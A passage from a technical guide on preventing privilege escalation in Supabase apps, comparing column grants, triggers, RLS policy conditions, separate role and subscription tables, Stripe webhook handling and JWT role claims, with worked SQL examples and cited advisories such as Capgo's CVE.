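grant select, insert, update, delete on table profiles to service_role;
```

This brings back the list of fields that the old handler had. The last line is for the app's server code, such as the program that sets `plan` after a payment. `service_role` bypasses row-level security, but it still needs grants. (An app that creates profiles from the browser would also need the insert grant from earlier.)

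### Does `select *` stop working?

Supabase calls column privileges an advanced feature and doesn't recommend them for most users. It suggests using policies with a separate table for user roles instead. It has also moved the dashboard page for column privileges into a section for preview features.

The guide warns that restricted roles can't use `select *`, the usual way to request every column, and must name the columns instead. At the end, it adds that after you turn off a column privilege, you can't use that column at all, and that inserts, updates, deletes and `select *` will all fail. For a typical app, that would mean rewriting most of the code that reads profiles, which would deter most developers.

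The remedy above requires none of that rewriting, because Postgres treats select and update as separate privileges. `select *` needs permission to read every column, and revoking update doesn't change that permission. Ana can still load her whole profile, including the `role` she can no longer change. Updates to `display_name` and `bio` still work, as the replay showed, and deletes depend on their own grant.

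The warning is correct for a different case, which the `passwd` example includes. When Alice asks for the whole table, she gets "permission denied" because she has no permission to read `pwhash`, the password column. When she names only columns she may read, the query works. She can also update her own `pwhash` without being able to read it, so lacking permission for one operation on a column doesn't prevent her from having permission for another.

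A developer might still want to restrict reading on `profiles`, for instance so that members can't see who pays for a plan. `select *` will then fail, as will any call in Supabase's browser library that asks for all columns. A read grant that is too narrow can also break updates. According to Crunchy Data's *Privileges*, a copy of the Postgres 17 manual's chapter, an update needs select permission on any column whose existing values it refers to. Ana's update looks for the row where `id` is `a1`, so she must be able to read `id`.

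### Keeping the grants in place

Column grants need maintenance. If the developer adds a `website` column and a box for it on the profile page, saving will fail until somebody also runs `grant update (website)`. This is annoying, but the error appears the first time anyone tests the page. With a table-level grant, every user can write to a new `credits` column as soon as it exists, and nothing on the page looks wrong. I expect most developers who have accidentally left a column writable would prefer the failed save.

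Supabase's tools used to make column privileges harder to maintain. Many developers change their database first, then let a program compare the old and new versions and write the migration. In the support thread *Enable/Disabled Column-level privileges from the config.toml*, Pondia reported having to write column grants into migrations by hand, and that the comparison tool, migra, then tried to revert them in every later migration. This is one user's experience, though another participant also believed that migrations didn't handle column privileges. A developer who applied a migration that reverted the grants without reading it could lose the protection while making an unrelated change.

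The company has since replaced migra. *Declarative Schemas 2.0 with pg-delta* (Valleteau and Xie, 2026) announced a new comparison tool whose migrations include grants and policy changes, which migra could miss. The new tool became the default in version 3 of the command-line tool, released on November 2. Teams still on version 2 should keep checking their generated migrations for changes to grants.

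### Administrators lose access too

The largest cost falls on the app's real administrators. Suppose one of them opens the admin page and gives Ben a paid plan:

```sql
update profiles set plan = 'pro' where id = 'b2';
```

The app has a policy that lets administrators update any profile, but when this administrator tries to change `plan`, Postgres returns "permission denied for table profiles". The request runs as `authenticated`, like Ana's, and that role may no longer update `plan`. Postgres checks grants before policies, so it rejects the request before applying the administrator policy.

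In the `passwd` example, the administrator avoids this problem by having a separate Postgres role with its own grants on the whole table. Supabase's standard setup has no such role for an app's administrators, so any column grant applies equally to them and to other signed-in users.

Role and plan changes then have to go through server code that uses the secret key, or through a database function that checks who is calling. If the app's owner sets roles by hand in the Supabase dashboard, nothing needs to change. But if the app has an admin page that writes to `profiles` from the browser, that page will break as soon as the column grants are in place. Granting update on the whole table again would fix the page, but it would also let Ana write to the role and plan columns again.

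## Triggers and policy conditions that keep a column unchanged

A trigger is a function the database runs automatically when a row changes. It can compare the old row with the new one and check who sent the update, so it can let the app's administrators change a column while blocking other users, which a column grant can't do.

```sql
create function private.guard_profile()
returns trigger
language plpgsql
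set search_path = ''
as $$
begin
  if new.role is distinct from old.role then
    raise exception 'role cannot be changed';
  end if;
  return new;
end;
$$;

create trigger guard_profile
before update on profiles
for each row execute function private.guard_profile();
```

`old` is the stored row and `new` is the row Postgres is about to save. The own-row policy and the table-level grant can stay unchanged. When Ana sends `role = 'admin'`, both still allow the update, but the trigger stops it with an error because `role` is `user` in the old row and `admin` in the new one. When she edits her bio, `role` is the same in both rows, so Postgres saves the edit. Because the trigger compares values, a profile page that sends the whole row back also keeps working, which it would not under column grants.

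The comparison uses `is distinct from` because `<>` misses a change to or from NULL. The example table allows NULL in `role`, and a few rows from an old import might have one. If Ana's stored role is NULL, `new.role <> old.role` evaluates to NULL. The `if` treats that as false and skips the error, so Ana becomes an administrator.

### Raising an error or restoring the old value

The trigger could instead put the old value back and carry on:

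```sql
new.role := old.role;
```

If Ana sends a new bio together with `"role": "admin"`, this version saves the bio and ignores the submitted role, as the old handler did, while the version that raises an error saves neither.

When a page holds stale data, a trigger that restores the stored value works better than one that raises an error. Suppose Ana opens her profile page, buys the `pro` plan in another tab, then goes back and saves her bio. If the page sends the whole row, the update includes `plan: "free"`. Raising an error would reject her bio edit, while restoring the stored value would save the bio and leave her on `pro`.

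The drawback of restoring the old value is that the save still appears to succeed. An administrator who changes Ben's plan on a page the trigger doesn't exempt will see no error, and Ben will still be on the free plan. The missing error can also mislead testers. A Supabase security guide by AI Courses has readers try to set `is_admin` from the browser console and check that an error comes back. With a restoring trigger, the attack fails without an error, so the tester has to read the row again to see whether the value changed.

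Raising an error is usually the better choice for updates, since a correct profile page never triggers it. A plain `raise exception` also returns the code P0001, which distinguishes it from a missing grant or a failed policy, both of which return 42501.

### Letting the right people through

As written, the trigger blocks everyone from changing the column. `service_role` and `postgres` bypass row-level security but not triggers, so the owner couldn't appoint an administrator even from the dashboard. AI Courses publishes a trigger with the same problem. It rejects every change to `stripe_account_id`, even from the server code that would normally save a seller's account there.

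The trigger therefore needs exemptions, and it can identify the writer in two ways. It can check `current_user`, which is the Postgres role in force at that moment. It can also use `auth.jwt() ->> 'role'` to read the token's role claim, which PostgREST stored for the request.

| Where the update comes from | `current_user` | Token's role |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's browser | `authenticated` | `authenticated` |
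| An app administrator's browser | `authenticated` | `authenticated` |
| Server code with the secret key | `service_role` | `service_role` |
| The dashboard's SQL editor | `postgres` | NULL, as there is no token |
| A security definer function owned by `postgres`, called from a browser | `postgres` | `authenticated` |

Neither value separates Ana from the app's administrator, so that exemption has to look up the stored role. These lines go at the start of the function:

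```sql
if current_user in ('postgres', 'service_role') then
  return new;
end if;
if private.is_admin() then
  return new;
end if;
```

`is_admin()` reads the sender's row in `profiles`. When Ana tries to promote herself, the new value isn't in the table yet, so the function still reads `user` and returns false. A real administrator can now change Ben's plan from the browser, if the app also has the policy that lets administrators update other people's rows. But the trigger doesn't check existing values. Anyone who promoted themselves before it was added is still an administrator and is now exempt from it, so the developer should check the list of administrators the same day they add the trigger.

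The last row of the table is a reason to prefer `current_user` over the token. Suppose a security definer function checks a voucher code and then sets `plan`. When Ana calls it from her browser, the token's role stays `authenticated`, so a trigger that tests the token would block a change the developer meant to allow. In the SQL editor, where the claim is NULL, the result of a token test depends on how it is written. `if role_claim = 'service_role' then return new` doesn't exempt the owner, while `if role_claim <> 'service_role' then raise exception` lets the owner through, but only because the comparison is NULL.

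Developers can easily test the wrong claim. In the forum thread *Prevent supabase client updateUser (need help with trigger)*, a developer tried to exempt the server by testing whether the token's `sub` claim equals `service_role`. The exemption never applies because `sub` holds the user's id.

Server code can also lose its exemption. According to Supabase, a request with the secret key runs as `service_role` only if it carries no user's login token. If the server code forwards Ana's token with the key, the request runs as `authenticated` and the trigger rejects it.

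### Why the trigger function must not be a security definer

The exemption works only if the trigger function runs with the caller's permissions, which is the default. If `guard_profile` is marked `security definer`, `current_user` inside it is the function's owner, normally `postgres`, no matter who sent the update. The first `if` is then true for Ana, so she can change her role. Reversing the test to `if current_user = 'authenticated'` doesn't help, because that condition is never true and the function never raises the error.

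`session_user` stays the same inside a security definer function, but it can't be used to distinguish browser requests from server requests. It identifies the account that opened the connection, and PostgREST uses the same account for both.

This mistake is easy to make because the best-known trigger function in Supabase apps, `handle_new_user`, does need `security definer`. It creates a `profiles` row when someone signs up. Supabase's *dashboard errors when managing users* explains that the database role in charge of logins has only the permissions its own job requires, so without `security definer` the function couldn't write to `profiles`. A developer or code generator that uses this function as a template for a guard also copies `security definer`, which disables the guard. Every legitimate edit still works, so nothing looks broken.

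### New rows and upserts

A BEFORE UPDATE trigger doesn't run when Ben creates his row, and an insert has no old row to compare with. The insert trigger has to check against fixed values:

```sql
create function private.guard_new_profile()
returns trigger
language plpgsql
set search_path = ''
as $$
begin
  if current_user <> 'service_role'
     and (new.role is distinct from 'user'
          or new.plan is distinct from 'free') then
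    raise exception 'new profiles start as user and free';
  end if;
  return new;
end;
$$;

create trigger guard_new_profile
before insert on profiles
for each row execute function private.guard_new_profile();
```

This one deliberately doesn't exempt `postgres`, because of `handle_new_user`. The published version of that function fills in the name and picture from `raw_user_meta_data`, which the person signing up supplies. If a generated version copies `role` from the same place, Ben can sign up with `role: "admin"` among his details. The insert then runs as `postgres`, so a guard that exempts `postgres` would let it through. (The owner will have to disable the trigger briefly when importing existing administrators through the SQL editor.)

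An upsert runs the insert trigger first, even if the row already exists. If the row exists, Postgres then runs the update trigger too. A "save profile" button that upserts only `id`, `display_name` and `bio` passes both triggers, because the missing columns take their defaults in the proposed row and the update doesn't change them. If the button sends the whole row, a paying customer gets an error from the insert trigger because their plan isn't `free`.

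Here, silently correcting the role would be much worse than raising an error. Suppose the insert trigger set `new.role := 'user'` and an administrator edited their bio in an app that saves profiles by upserting the whole row. Postgres would carry the corrected value into the update, and the update trigger would allow the change because it exempts administrators, so the administrator would lose their admin role.

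### Trigger order and `UPDATE OF`

When a table has several triggers for the same event, they run in alphabetical order by name, according to PostgreSQL's *trigger definition* page. Each BEFORE trigger receives the row as the previous one left it, so `guard_profile` misses any changes made by a trigger whose name comes later alphabetically.

Suppose the app has a `settings` column holding JSON, and a trigger called `unpack_settings` that copies any matching keys from it into the ordinary columns. Ana updates `settings` to `{"role": "admin"}`. `guard_profile` runs first and returns the row because `role` hasn't changed yet. `unpack_settings` then sets `role` to `admin`, and Postgres saves it. Renaming the guard's trigger `zz_guard_profile` makes it run last, so it also checks the change made by `unpack_settings`.

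PostgreSQL tests WITH CHECK conditions after all BEFORE triggers have run, so a policy condition on `role` would have blocked Ana's trick regardless of the trigger names.

Some developers limit the trigger to one column:

```sql
create trigger guard_profile
before update of role on profiles
for each row execute function private.guard_profile();
```

This version stops Ana's direct attempt but not the `settings` attack. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE TRIGGER* page, such a trigger runs only if the update command names one of the listed columns, or a column from which Postgres calculates a listed one. Whether the value changed doesn't matter. The command in the `settings` attack names only `settings`, so this trigger never runs, whatever its name.

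In PostgreSQL's *Clarification of triggers with 'OF column_name' in 'Overview of Trigger Behavior'* (2022), a user reports that updating the column `alpha` ran one trigger, which changed `beta`, but that this change didn't run a second trigger with a column list. The second trigger ran when the user removed the list or added `alpha` to it.

A `when (old.role is distinct from new.role)` clause is a safer way to skip unnecessary calls to the trigger function. Postgres evaluates it just before the function would run, so the check reflects any changes earlier triggers made to the row.

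### A list of forbidden columns or a list of permitted ones

So far the update trigger protects only `role`. The developer could add another `if` for `plan` and one for each later privileged column. The trigger would then contain a list of forbidden columns, and a new privileged column would be unprotected if whoever added it forgot to extend the list.

Lists of protected columns can easily become inconsistent. The AI Courses guide gives three for the same table, and each is different. Its example policy protects `is_admin`, `stripe_account_id` and `is_subscribed`. The trigger it offers as an alternative leaves out `is_subscribed`, so a reader who picks the trigger lets users skip the paywall. The condition for new rows covers `is_admin` and `is_subscribed` but leaves out `stripe_account_id`.

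A list of permitted columns avoids this. In *Help with Implementing Supabase RLS Policy for Specific Field Update*, de Paula asked how to let visitors change only the `access_count` of an advertisement, and a forum volunteer suggested column privileges or a trigger that sets every other column back to its old value. The idea is right, but if the developer writes out one assignment per column, the trigger is again a list of forbidden columns and won't protect any column added later.

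Comparing the rows as JSON solves that:

```sql
if (to_jsonb(new) - array['display_name', 'bio'])
   is distinct from
   (to_jsonb(old) - array['display_name', 'bio']) then
  raise exception 'only display_name and bio can be changed';
end if;
```

`to_jsonb` turns a row into a JSON object with one entry per column, and the minus sign removes the entries the user may edit. If Ana sends a new bio and `role = 'admin'`, Postgres compares these:

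```
old: {"id": "a1", "role": "user",  "plan": "free"}
new: {"id": "a1", "role": "admin", "plan": "free"}
```

The two objects differ, so the update fails. If the user sends only the bio, they match. A new `credits` column appears in both objects automatically, and users can't change it until a developer adds it to the list of editable columns.

This version can block legitimate saves. Many tables have an `updated_at` column that another trigger sets to the current time. If the guard runs last, as it should, it detects that change and rejects every save until the developer adds `updated_at` to the list. Adding it is harmless because the other trigger overwrites whatever Ana sends.

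Stored generated columns, which Postgres calculates from other columns, cause the same problem. An example is a search column built from `display_name` and `bio`. Postgres computes these columns after the BEFORE triggers run, so when the guard runs, the old row has a value and the new row has none. They need to go on the list too, which is also safe because users can't write to them directly. Both problems appear the first time anyone tests the profile page.

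Inserts can't be checked as neatly, because the trigger doesn't have each column's default to compare against. The column grant on insert from the previous section already lists the permitted columns, and it works well alongside this trigger. It seldom hinders administrators, who rarely create profiles for other people from the browser.

### A policy condition that compares with the stored value

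Some developers would rather keep the whole rule in the policy, but as Idris found in *Restrict columns with RLS*, a policy can't select the old row the way a trigger can. The usual workaround fetches the stored value with a subquery:

```sql
create policy "Users can update their own profile"
on profiles for update to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = id )
with check (
  (select auth.uid()) = id
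  and role = (
    select p.role from profiles p
    where p.id = (select auth.uid())
  )
);
```

The first `role` belongs to the proposed row and `p.role` comes from the table. Both describe Ana's row, but they can differ during the update because a Postgres statement reads from a snapshot, a fixed view of the data from when the statement began. According to a comment in PostgreSQL's source code, a subquery "will not see any updates executed by the outer query". So when Ana sends `role = 'admin'`, the condition compares `admin` with `user` and fails. When a real administrator edits their bio, it compares `admin` with `admin` and passes, whereas the simpler condition `role = 'user'` would wrongly reject the edit.

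A separate update policy for administrators can still let them change other people's roles, because Postgres combines the policies with OR. AI Courses recommends this pattern over a trigger for most apps built with AI tools, saying it is easier to understand and audit.

The policy condition also fails when the stored role is NULL. PostgreSQL raises an error if a WITH CHECK condition is false or NULL. If Ana's stored role is NULL and she edits only her bio, the condition compares NULL with NULL, which gives NULL, so Postgres rejects her edit, as it would any other update to that row. In the trigger, a careless comparison with NULL had the opposite effect and let every change through.

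The AI Courses policy compares `stripe_account_id` with `=`. That column would normally be NULL for anyone who hasn't connected a Stripe account, which is nearly everyone on most sites, and none of those users could save their profiles. A developer who tests with a seller's account wouldn't notice the problem. Replacing `=` with `is not distinct from` fixes it.

One drawback of the snapshot is that it can let an administrator undo her own demotion. Suppose Ana really is an administrator and the owner is removing her rights. If her request to set `role = 'admin'` starts just before the owner's change commits, it waits for that change to finish and then continues. Its subquery still reads the earlier snapshot, where she was an administrator, so the condition passes and her update restores the role. The gap is very short, so she would need luck or a great many requests. The trigger doesn't have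 this weakness, because `old` is the latest version of the row, which Postgres has locked by then.

### When Postgres reports infinite recursion

The subquery reads `profiles`, so Postgres applies the select policies of `profiles` to it. This can cause error 42P17, "infinite recursion detected in policy for relation". Supabase's *RLS policy causes infinite recursion* lists two causes: a policy that queries its own table, and policies on different tables that lead back to each other. A policy that queries its own table doesn't always cause the error, because the policy above does so and works with the select policy in our example, `using ( true )`.

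The rule is in PostgreSQL's source code. While Postgres prepares Ana's update, it collects the policies on `profiles`. If any of them contains a sub-select, Postgres adds `profiles` to a list of tables in progress and processes each sub-select. One of them reads `profiles`, so Postgres collects that table's select policies. If any of those also contains a sub-select, Postgres raises the error because `profiles` is already on the list, regardless of which table the second sub-select reads.

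A select policy that wraps `auth.uid()` in a select is therefore enough to cause the error, once the update policy has a subquery on the same table. `(select auth.uid())` reads no table and couldn't recurse, but it counts as a sub-select. With the update policy above in place, Ana's bio edit depends on how the developer wrote the rule for reading:

| Select policy on `profiles` | Ana edits her bio |
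|---|---|
| `using ( true )` | saved |
| `using ( auth.uid() = id )` | saved |
| `using ( (select auth.uid()) = id )` | error 42P17 |

Any other select policy that applies to her counts too, so a wrapped `(select private.is_admin())` in a policy for administrators would also break the edit. A `for all` policy that contains the subquery breaks the edit on its own, because it also applies to reads. PostgreSQL marks a policy as containing a sub-select if either of its conditions has one, so this happens even if the sub-select is only in WITH CHECK. The code in PostgreSQL's *code coverage report* (2026), from a test run on November 15, still passes this mark on in the same way.

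Supabase recommends the form in the third row of the table because the wrapper lets Postgres call `auth.uid()` once per statement instead of once per row. A developer can follow this performance advice on one policy and break another. Reads still work, so the profile page loads but fails to save.

This seems to be what happened to eric44 in *Recursion errors?*, after an AI tool wrote the policies for a `profiles` table. Upserts began failing with error 42P17. One policy used a subquery on `profiles` to stop users from changing a `folder` column. The select policy had been public, but eric44 had since restricted it to the user's own row. Removing the `select` around `auth.uid()` made the error go away. A forum volunteer said the wrapper couldn't cause recursion and blamed the `folder` policy, but the error required both. The upsert would have failed for new users too, because PostgreSQL adds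 the update policies to every upsert of this kind before it checks whether the row exists.

Unwrapping `auth.uid()` is a fragile fix, as the next person to tidy the policies for speed will bring the error back. The volunteer suggested moving the lookup into a security definer function:

```sql
create function private.my_role()
returns text
language sql stable
security definer set search_path = ''
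as $$
  select role from public.profiles
  where id = (select auth.uid())
$$;
```

The condition becomes `role is not distinct from (select private.my_role())`. The function runs as `postgres`, which bypasses row-level security, so no select policy applies inside it and the policy doesn't recurse. `security definer` is right here because the function only looks up a value and doesn't test who is calling. The permitted-list trigger is less work to maintain, because the policy needs a helper function for each protected column, or one that returns several values, and still has to list every forbidden column.

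Postgres may eventually handle recursive RLS policies better. In May, Dave (2026) wrote to the Postgres developers' list about a student research project on the problem, in *Seeking Guidance on Fixing the Cyclic RLS Policy / Infinite Recursion Bug*.

The 42P17 error can make a broken fix look correct. While it is blocking every update to `profiles`, Ana's attempt to become an administrator fails too, so a test that tries only the attack will pass. ClawHub's *Supabase Security Audit*, a set of instructions and scripts for AI agents, lists an update policy with no check on `role` or `email` as its most common critical finding. It supplies SQL to fix this and has the agent rerun the audit to confirm the fix. The agent should also sign in as an ordinary user and save a new bio, to check that permitted updates still work.

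## Storing roles and plans where users cannot write

Column grants, triggers and policy conditions all leave `role` in a row that Ana may edit, but limit what she can do to it. Supabase usually advises moving the role to a separate table that users have no permission to change. If the plan is moved out too, `profiles` can keep its simple policy of letting users update their own rows, because Ana gains nothing by falsifying the remaining columns.

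### A separate table for roles

```sql
create table user_roles (
  user_id uuid primary key references auth.users on delete cascade,
  role text not null check (role in ('moderator', 'admin'))
);

alter table user_roles enable row level security;
revoke all on table user_roles from anon, authenticated;
```

Only people with special rights have a row in this table. Ana and Ben don't have one, so the app treats them as ordinary users. Signing up doesn't write to the table.

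If Ana tries to insert a row for herself, she gets a "permission denied" error because she has no grant. If an AI agent sees that error and runs the table-level grant suggested in PostgREST's hint, her insert will still fail, because the table has no policies and row-level security allows nothing without one.

Policies on other tables still need to know who is an administrator. A subquery in a policy runs with the permissions of whoever sent the request, so a policy that read `user_roles` directly would give Ana an error. Supabase recommends reading the table through a security definer function:

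```sql
create or replace function private.is_admin()
returns boolean
language sql stable
security definer set search_path = ''
as $$
  select exists (
    select 1 from public.user_roles
    where user_id = (select auth.uid()) and role = 'admin'
  )
$$;

revoke execute on function private.is_admin() from public;
grant usage on schema private to authenticated;
grant execute on function private.is_admin() to authenticated;
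```

The function runs as its owner, `postgres`, which can read the table. `auth.uid()` still returns the sender's id, because it comes from the login token and doesn't depend on which Postgres role runs the function.

`search_path` is the list of schemas in which Postgres looks for a name that has no schema in front of it. If callers could change that list, they could make the function read their own fake `user_roles` table. With an empty list, every name inside the function has to include its schema. Ana can't create tables through the Data API, so the empty list is mostly a precaution, but it has no downside.

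The `private` schema keeps the function out of the Data API, which makes every function in an exposed schema available to browsers. Policies can still use the function. The `revoke` line is included because every role can execute a new function by default, as PostgREST's *Database Authorization* points out.

### Moving the existing roles

`create or replace` keeps the function's identity, so every policy that already calls `private.is_admin()` starts using the new table immediately. The invoices policy in the example looks up `profiles.role` itself, so the developer has to change it:

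```sql
alter policy "Admins can read all invoices" on invoices
using ( (select private.is_admin()) );
```

The old values can then move across:

```sql
insert into user_roles (user_id, role)
select id, role from profiles where role in ('moderator', 'admin');

alter table profiles drop column role;
```

The owner should read the list of administrators before running the insert, since it also copies anyone who has promoted themselves.

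Trying to drop the `role` column shows which policies still read it, because the command fails and the error lists them. Adding `cascade` makes the command succeed by deleting those policies, which is rarely what the developer wants. Postgres doesn't search the text of functions, so the developer has to check those separately. For example, if the trigger that compares `new.role` with `old.role` is still there after the column is dropped, every profile save will fail.

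Leaving the old column in place can let people keep rights after their role is removed. Capgo, a service that delivers updates to mobile apps, had this flaw because it stored rights in two places. VulnCheck's *Capgo* advisory says that when someone removed a top administrator's role, an older column called `user_right` kept its value. Two functions still relied on that column, so the demoted person could continue to delete certain app versions in bulk across the whole organization.

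### How an administrator changes a role

Administrators' requests also run as `authenticated`, so they need a function that checks who is calling before it makes the change:

```sql
create function private.set_user_role(target uuid, new_role text)
returns void
language plpgsql
security definer set search_path = ''
as $$
begin
  if not private.is_admin() then
    raise exception 'only administrators can change roles';
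  end if;
  if target = (select auth.uid()) then
    raise exception 'you cannot change your own role';
  end if;

  if new_role = 'user' then
    delete from public.user_roles where user_id = target;
  else
    insert into public.user_roles (user_id, role)
    values (target, new_role)
    on conflict (user_id) do update set role = excluded.role;
  end if;
end;
$$;
```

The second check stops the only administrator from removing their own rights by accident. The table's own rules reject misspelled or missing roles.

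The browser can't reach this function yet, because `private` isn't exposed. A small ordinary function in `public` passes the call on:

```sql
create function public.set_user_role(target uuid, new_role text)
returns void
language sql set search_path = ''
as $$ select private.set_user_role(target, new_role) $$;

revoke execute on function
  private.set_user_role(uuid, text), public.set_user_role(uuid, text)
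from public, anon;
grant execute on function
  private.set_user_role(uuid, text), public.set_user_role(uuid, text)
to authenticated;
```

The admin page then makes one call:

```js
await supabase.rpc("set_user_role", { target: "b2", new_role: "moderator" });
```

Ana can make the same call and reach the inner function, where only the first `if` stops her. Without that check, any signed-in user could appoint anyone else. According to VulnCheck, Capgo's `apply_usage_overage` function also ran with its owner's permissions, but it carried out billing operations without checking the caller. Its safety therefore depended entirely on who had permission to execute it.

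### The first administrator

`set_user_role` accepts calls only from administrators, and a new app has none. The owner signs up like any other user and then runs this in the dashboard's SQL editor:

```sql
insert into user_roles (user_id, role)
select id, 'admin' from auth.users where email = 'owner@example.com';
```

This works because the editor runs as `postgres`, which owns the table. The editor should report one inserted row, or zero if nobody has signed up with that address yet. If the app doesn't require users to confirm their email, someone else may have registered the owner's address, so it is safer to copy the id from the dashboard's user list after signing in.

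Some code makes users administrators automatically at signup, which is hard to do safely. If the first person to register becomes the administrator, a stranger may register before the owner. Demo apps sometimes promote anyone whose email address contains a certain word. Ben could add that word to his address and still receive the mail, because many providers deliver mail for `ben+anything@` to `ben@`.

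### Plans and the payment notice

Ana should be able to see her plan, so this table lets her read it:

```sql
create table subscriptions (
  user_id uuid primary key references auth.users on delete cascade,
  plan text not null default 'free'
);

alter table subscriptions enable row level security;
revoke all on table subscriptions from anon, authenticated;
grant select on table subscriptions to authenticated;
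grant select, insert, update on table subscriptions to service_role;

create policy "Users can view their own subscription"
on subscriptions for select to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = user_id );
```

Horizon UI, which makes website templates, publishes a subscriptions table with a similar viewing policy. Only server code writes to the table, and only after the payment company confirms a payment. Rapidevelopers' *How to Integrate Supabase with Stripe* describes the usual arrangement. Stripe sends a webhook, an automatic request to an address on the app's server, each time something happens to a payment. An Edge Function receives it, checks Stripe's signature and updates the database.

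When Ana clicks "upgrade", the server starts a payment with Stripe and attaches her id, which it takes from her login token. She pays on Stripe's page. Stripe then calls the Edge Function, whose central part looks like this:

```js
const event = await stripe.webhooks.constructEventAsync(
  await req.text(),
  req.headers.get("Stripe-Signature"),
  webhookSecret
);

if (event.type === "checkout.session.completed" &&
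    event.data.object.payment_status === "paid") {
  await adminClient.from("subscriptions").upsert({
    user_id: event.data.object.client_reference_id,
    plan: "pro",
  });
}
```

The first statement fails if the signature doesn't match. Stripe has no login token for the app, so the function must accept requests without one, and anybody who knows its address can send it a message. Without the signature check, Ana could send her own notice saying she had paid. The signature depends on the exact text of the message and on a secret that only Stripe and the app's server hold, so she can't forge a notice or edit a real one. `adminClient` uses the Supabase secret key, so the update bypasses row-level security.

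The `payment_status` test is there because some payment methods take days to clear. An app that accepts them must also handle the later notice that the money has arrived, and notices of cancellations and failed renewals. If the app sells several plans, it should use the price Stripe reports to identify which one Ana bought, because she could change a plan name sent by her browser.

A common shortcut is to set the customer's plan when Stripe sends them back to the app's "thank you" page, but a user can open that page without paying.

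### A subscriptions table that users could edit

A separate table doesn't help if it has the same own-row update policy as `profiles`. The code for eny.space, a website that sells subscriptions through Stripe and stores its data in Supabase, includes a migration that fixes this mistake. The site's `subscriptions` table had a policy called "Users can update own subscriptions", and the important line of eny.space's migration removes it:

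```sql
DROP POLICY "Users can update own subscriptions" ON subscriptions;
```

A comment calls this a security fix and says all updates must come from webhooks or validated server code. With no other policy allowing updates, a user who tries to set their own subscription to "active" changes no rows.

The migration checks whether a policy with exactly that name exists, so that it is safe to run twice. If someone had renamed the policy in the dashboard, the migration would finish without an error and leave the policy in place. It also doesn't revoke the update grant, so a new update policy would let users write to the table again. Revoking the grant too would block those writes even if someone added such a policy.

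Another migration, *001 subscriptions*, blocks updates for the same reason, but lets users insert their own subscription row if its `status` is `incomplete`. This condition stops Ben from creating an active subscription, but he can still choose the values of the other columns unless grants or triggers restrict them. If the server creates the row, users don't need permission to insert it.

### Roles in the login token

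A role can also be stored in the login token, where policies can read it without querying a table. Supabase copies two sets of extra information about each user into the token: `app_metadata`, which only the server can change, and `user_metadata`, which users can change themselves because it is meant for things like their name.

This condition is safe:

```sql
using ( (select auth.jwt()) -> 'app_metadata' ->> 'role' = 'admin' )
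```

With `user_metadata` in its place, Ana could become an administrator with one line in the browser console:

```js
await supabase.auth.updateUser({ data: { role: "admin" } });
```

Her next token would contain the new role, correctly signed, because Supabase doesn't check whether what Ana wrote about herself is true.

Supabase's database linter, which checks for known mistakes, reports an error when a policy refers to `user_metadata`. It looks at the policies themselves, so it can miss one that calls a function that reads the field. Supabase's *RLS References user_metadata* uses almost the same attack as its example, with `is_admin: true`. According to the page, no single fix works for every case, and Supabase support can help. For a role, the developer can usually switch to `app_metadata` or a roles table, but should check the existing values before copying them, since users may have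 written them.

A sign-up trigger that copies a role from this metadata is as dangerous with a separate table as it was with `profiles`. The trigger in Supabase's *User Management* guide copies only a first and last name, but a marketplace might also ask new users whether they want to buy or sell, and extend it like this:

```sql
insert into public.user_roles (user_id, role)
values (new.id, new.raw_user_meta_data ->> 'role');
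```

The form offers two choices, but Ben can send `admin` instead, and the missing grants on `user_roles` don't stop the trigger. A safe version accepts only the harmless choices:

```sql
case when new.raw_user_meta_data ->> 'role' = 'seller'
     then 'seller' else 'buyer' end
```

(The table's list of allowed roles would need both values too.)

### The delay before a changed claim takes effect

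A token keeps its claims until the browser gets a new token, and Supabase's tokens last an hour by default. Suppose an administrator signs in at 9:55 and the owner removes her role at 10:00. Policies that read the token will treat her as an administrator until 10:55, but those that call the `is_admin()` function above will stop her on her next request.

The delay matters more when someone loses a role than when they gain one, because only the person gaining a role has a reason to refresh their session. Deleting the account doesn't help, since Supabase says a deleted user's token remains valid until it expires. Shorter-lived tokens reduce the delay but don't remove it.

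An app can use both a table and a claim. Supabase's *Custom Claims & Role-based Access Control (RBAC)* describes a `user_roles` table that browsers can't access and a hook, a function that Supabase's login service runs just before it issues a token. The hook looks up the user's role in the table and adds it to the token as `user_role`, because PostgREST already uses the `role` claim to choose the Postgres role. Policies can then read the user's role from the token, and the developer only has to maintain the copy in the table, but a role change still doesn't reach the token until a new one is issued.

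The lookup is the better default for a small app, and it adds little overhead if the policy wraps the function call in a `select`. Claims make more sense for busy apps that can tolerate an hour's delay. They are poorly suited to long lists, such as every team a user belongs to, because the token often has to fit in a cookie and some browsers limit each cookie to 4,096 bytes.

### When administrators can write too much

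The guide also has a `role_permissions` table, which says what each role may do. Administrators can delete channels and messages, while moderators can delete only messages. The SQL printed on the page removes users' access to `user_roles` but not to `role_permissions`, and it doesn't enable row-level security on either. It refers readers to GitHub for the full schema. If a developer copies only the printed SQL into a project with the old default grants and no automatic row-level security, a moderator can run this:

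```sql
insert into role_permissions (role, permission)
values ('moderator', 'channels.delete');
```

If users can write to the table that defines each role's permissions, one of them could let every moderator delete channels without changing anyone's role. That table needs the same protection as the table that assigns roles to users.

Capgo records each organization member's rights in a table called `org_users`. In versions before 12.128.2, a broken policy on that table let an Admin become a Super Admin, according to VulnCheck's *Capgo* advisory on CVE-2026-56251. Capgo's *Access Control Reference* says that an Admin can manage members and apps but can't delete the organization, change its billing or promote anyone to Super Admin.

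Tenable's *CVE-2026-56251* (2026) dates the record to June 21 and links to Capgo's own advisory on GitHub, GHSA-9xqh-f26v-9c9h. The flaw scored 7.0 out of 10, even though an attacker has to be an administrator already. Version 12.128.2 is the first that the records don't list as affected. Neither record prints the broken policy, but one like this would have the same effect:

```sql
create policy "Admins can change members' rights"
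on org_users for update to authenticated
using ( private.is_org_admin(org_id) )
with check ( private.is_org_admin(org_id) );
```

It checks whether the sender is an administrator of the organization, but not which rights they are handing out. This is the `profiles` flaw one level up. Capgo couldn't simply take away administrators' ability to change roles, because managing members is part of their job. The rule also has to compare ranks:

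```sql
with check (
  private.is_org_admin(org_id)
  and (user_right <> 'super_admin'
       or private.is_org_super_admin(org_id))
)
```

The USING condition needs the same addition, or an ordinary administrator could demote a Super Admin. Similarly, `set_user_role` checks only that the caller is an administrator, so if the example app later gained an `owner` role above `admin`, any administrator could appoint an owner.

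### Comparing the remedies

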